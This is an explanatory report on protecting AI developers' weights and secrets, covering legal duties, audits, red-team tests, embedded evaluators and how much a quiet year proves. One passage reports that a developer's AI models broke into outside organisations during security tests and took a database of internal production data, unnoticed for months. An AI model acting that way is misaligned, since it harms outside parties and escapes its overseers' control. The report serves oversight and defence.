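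These duties leave a gap for AI secrets. Under SB 53, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a training method but no personal data from an unlisted American company that isn't critical infrastructure, the company would have no general duty to tell anyone. Companies may stay silent in such cases, as OpenAI did after the 2023 break-in at its staff forum. A company should usually tell the authorities even when it has no duty to, since they may know of other victims or recognise the attacker.

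None of the three jurisdictions bans all private companies from paying ransoms, but all restrict payments to sanctioned people or groups. US and British authorities can impose civil fines for such payments without proving that the payer knew who was receiving the money. US authorities treat a prompt report to the police as a reason for leniency.

Victims have difficulty knowing whom they are paying, because gangs change their names and affiliates move between gangs. The Gentlemen, for example, grew out of a group that had worked with another gang, Qilin. A victim should have a specialist check the gang's identity and payment address against sanctions lists, and keep a record of the check. A clean result lowers the risk of paying a sanctioned party but doesn't remove it, because the money may go to someone the gang hasn't named.

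North Carolina and Florida forbid their state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms. In July 2025 the UK government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and require other victims to notify it before paying. Those plans need legislation, so a British organisation should check whether they have become law before negotiating.

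## Checking that the protection works

When a developer says its secrets are safe, outsiders usually can't tell whether this is true. The evidence it can offer ranges from a published promise, which is easy to make, to the findings of an independent team that works inside the company for months.

### From promises to outsiders inside the company

Constantin reported that OpenAI told the Financial Times it takes protecting its technology "seriously and as a matter of national importance". Outsiders could not disprove that statement, whatever they discovered about OpenAI's security. A promise is more useful if it specifies which attacker the defences should stop and when they will be ready, because people can then see whether the company has missed the date. A statement in a stock-market filing is slightly more useful still, since shareholders can sue if it is misleading.

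A certificate at least means that an outside firm has reviewed some of a company's security. A common one, ISO 27001, confirms that the company has an orderly way of finding and managing security risks. But the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it may leave out the machines that hold the weights. The certifier also checks procedures without testing them through a simulated attack.

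In an audit of controls, the auditor checks whether particular safeguards worked over a period, often six months or a year. Auditors usually examine a sample. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people and programs with access to a weights store shouldn't have it. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of the 20. Checking 100 lowers that chance to about 12%. Software that compares all 1,000 with the list of approved users would do better than either sample.

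An auditor also tests the safeguards on a list, so an audit can miss a flaw that a thief could use. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, a post on a personal blog, notes that many organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model had passed audits for handling payment cards or health records, and that Mythos could still find thousands of flaws in their software. The post doesn't say which of the audited organisations had such flaws. Anthropic has said that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

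That number doesn't show how safe Anthropic is now, because it leaves out how serious the issues were and how many remain. A second, independent search would help estimate how many remain. If it turned up 500 issues and the first search had already found 450 of them, the first search probably found about 90% of the total. That would put the total at about 20,000, including 2,000 that the first search missed. The true total is probably higher, because issues that are hard to find tend to escape both searches.

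A hired attack team, or red team, gives better evidence because it has to do what a thief would do, and if it succeeds, it proves that the theft is possible. The company should set the team a clear pass-or-fail goal, such as copying 1% of the weights to an outside computer before anyone stops it. The company should also state the team's budget, time limit and starting point, for example an ordinary employee's login.

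Testers' failure to break in proves much less than a successful break-in would. Ten testers working for eight weeks put in 80 person-weeks, while an OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, can put in about 5,200. The rules of a test also usually forbid bribing or threatening staff, which a real spy might do.

Even a series of failures is only modest evidence. If a team has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the failures:

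p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If four attacks by a red team all fail, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. After ten failures, that upper limit is 26%. A company would need 29 failures in a row to bring it below 10%, and even that result would apply only to attackers no stronger than the testers. Red teams are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none are left.

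Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can see what happens between tests. A company can hide problems during a week-long audit, but it would find it harder to hide them for months from people who can talk to its staff. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to this arrangement in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

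OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's promise. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

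For preventing theft, what the assessors examine matters more than their access to Slack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes four assignments, which concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring would catch them if they didn't. An assessor could spend a year on those questions without checking whether a contractor can copy the weights. Until embedded evaluators are also assigned to check security, a test by an attack team with a clear goal is better evidence of whether secrets are safe.

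### What a quiet year proves

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state steals a company's weights in a given year, and a 25% chance that the company would notice such a theft within the year. If it notices nothing, the chance that a theft happened anyway is

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75) ≈ 16%

The numerator is the chance of an unnoticed theft, and the denominator is the chance that the company notices nothing all year, whether or not there was a theft. The quiet year lowers the estimated chance of a theft only from 20% to 16%. Ransomware gangs usually announce themselves, so a quiet year is much stronger evidence that they stole nothing. If the victim would learn of 95% of their thefts, the same calculation lowers the estimate from 20% to about 1%.

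Intrusions can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's own models broke into outside organisations during security tests as early as April 2026, and one took a database of internal production data. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found out only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to audit its security testing, which had involved 141,006 evaluations. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," said Gregory Allen, a former US defence official.

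Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The incidents involved models getting out rather than thieves breaking in, but a company can miss either if nobody reads the records.

A developer that says it knows of no breach should therefore say how likely it would have been to notice one. It can measure this by having a red team covertly take something and seeing whether anyone notices. If the tests showed that the developer would notice 80% of state thefts, a year with no detected theft would lower the estimate in the example from 20% to about 5%.

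### Where the main developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, as well as security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

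Two unnamed people are weak evidence, and a single level can hide differences within a company, which might meet SL3 where it trains its models but not where it serves them to customers. The report is still plausible, because the companies' own promises are mostly no more ambitious. The table quotes versions of their safety policies from 2025.

| Company | Operative words | What they leave open |
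|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights" | States that single the company out |
| OpenAI | "halt further development" of a model with critical abilities until it has set security standards for one | OpenAI decides what the standards are and whether it meets them |
| Google DeepMind | Security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for some dangerous abilities, and higher levels for automated AI research | How closely "generally aligned" has to match |
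| Meta | Protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Any measure that Meta considers too expensive |
| xAI | Enough security to keep key model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor" | States |

Companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied the standard in the table, it narrowed the standard to exclude insiders who already had access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned many of its requirements into public goals on which it grades itself. Outsiders should keep old copies of these policies to compare with new ones.

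Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as a sign that a company may write one document for the law and follow another in practice. If the two differ, an outsider needs to know which one the company can be penalised for breaking.

Four days before the Financial Times report, Amodei announced further voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Business Today, Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and is replacing some outside software with its own. It has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A delay hurts a company in a close race, so it is better evidence of effort than a statement of concern would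 be, but it doesn't show that the new environments would stop a thief.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties are recent and centre on models and their weights. They do much less to protect training methods, test answers or the minutes of meetings.

| Law | What developers must do | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Give the most capable general-purpose models, and the physical infrastructure behind them, adequate cybersecurity | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
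| California's SB 53 | Publish how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, and do what they have published | The state attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | A new state office, with the attorney general bringing cases | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

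Illinois has added duties of its own in SB 315.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that their security is adequate. A company that signs it must say which kinds of attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code also calls for security testing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the law.

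The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent requests to developers that month. Developers that respond give their evidence to the regulator, not to the public.

The American laws give companies more freedom. Under SB 53, a developer mainly has to describe its own security and then follow that description, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The penalties are also small. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €40 billion in revenue would be €1.2 billion, enough to change a decision about a security budget.

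In November, California's attorney general showed he was willing to take a leading developer to court by suing OpenAI over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. But that case concerns what the company's models did to others, so it may not establish how well a company has to guard its own weights.

### Letting outsiders judge without helping thieves

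Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping malicious actors is a strong reason to withhold a network plan or a list of unrepaired flaws, but commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for secrecy. According to CNA, information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions.

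Secrecy about the standard makes the problem worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that by early August the US government had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but kept it confidential. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, or even disclose which companies took part. If a company announced that it had passed, readers wouldn't know what requirements it had met. Publishing a general standard would give attackers little help, so there is much less reason to hide it than to hide a particular company's faults.

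One compromise is to publish a summary. No one else learns the secret, but the company decides what the summary includes. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A summary is more credible if an outside reviewer signs it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews that the public couldn't see. It tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on them, so that readers would know what they were taking on trust.

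A summary of a security test can be useful without describing the method. It could say that ten testers, starting with an ordinary employee's login, spent eight weeks trying to copy 1% of the weights and failed, and that two of the 14 faults they found are still open. This would let outsiders judge how hard the test was while giving a thief almost no information about where the open faults are.

A second compromise is to admit auditors whom the company has vetted and bound to secrecy. Under their agreement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but can't veto them, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they hide. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI. Without these rights, readers couldn't tell whether an auditor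 found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

Anthropic does not let METR see its models' architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Withholding the architecture is reasonable in a security audit, because someone can check who is able to copy a file, and try to copy it, without understanding how the model inside it works. A developer would have much less reason to withhold its access logs or network plan.

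The auditor's independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them and no standard for what they should see or report. An auditor whose next contract depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. Barring auditors from owning shares in the company, as Anthropic suggests, removes only part of that incentive.

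The third compromise is to report to a regulator, which can demand documents and compare companies. SB 53 lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The regulator needs specialists who can understand what it receives, and the public has to trust it to act. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to audit models. If the regulator also assigned the auditors, companies could no longer choose lenient ones.

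An auditor could combine these compromises by testing the defences, giving the details to the company and the regulator, and publishing the result and the limits of its access. That would be best for most developers, because outsiders would not have to rely on the company's own description of its defences.

Every detailed audit creates another secret worth stealing, because a thief could use the audit file to find weak defences. Attackers already target auditors: METR said attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A single break-in at an audit firm could expose its files on every developer it audits, and a break-in at a regulator could expose files on the whole industry.

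An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the file on the developer's premises, on a machine with no outside connection, and taking away only the conclusions. The developer should repair the worst faults before the auditor writes the full report. After each repair, the auditor can delete the steps for exploiting the fault and keep a short record of its severity and repair date. If 36 of 40 faults are fixed and their details deleted, a thief who gets the file learns how to exploit only the remaining four.

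### Ten questions to ask a developer

An outsider can ask these questions without asking for any dangerous detail.

| Question | Answer that should worry you |
|---|---|
| 1. Which attackers should your defences stop, for each kind of secret you hold? | "We follow industry best practice", or an answer that covers only weights |
| 2. What did you remove from your security policy the last time you changed it? | Nobody knows, or the company calls a weaker promise a clarification |
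| 3. Which systems do your certificates and audits cover? | Office computers and the public website, but not the machines that hold the weights |
| 4. Who last tried to steal your weights in a test, with what budget and starting access, and how far did they get? | Nobody has tried, or the testers had a week and couldn't touch the real systems |
| 5. How many people and programs could copy all the weights today? | There is no number, or the number leaves out contractors and administrators |
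| 6. How did you discover your last three security incidents? | Outsiders reported all three, or the company says it has never had any |
| 7. How far back do your access logs go, and who can delete them? | Ninety days, and the administrators whose actions they record |
| 8. How many serious faults are still open, and how old is the oldest? | The company says only how many it has fixed |
| 9. What did you refuse to show your auditors, and may they tell us? | The auditors need permission to answer |
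| 10. Where is the audit file, and when will the auditor delete the details? | On a consultant's ordinary network, with no deletion date |
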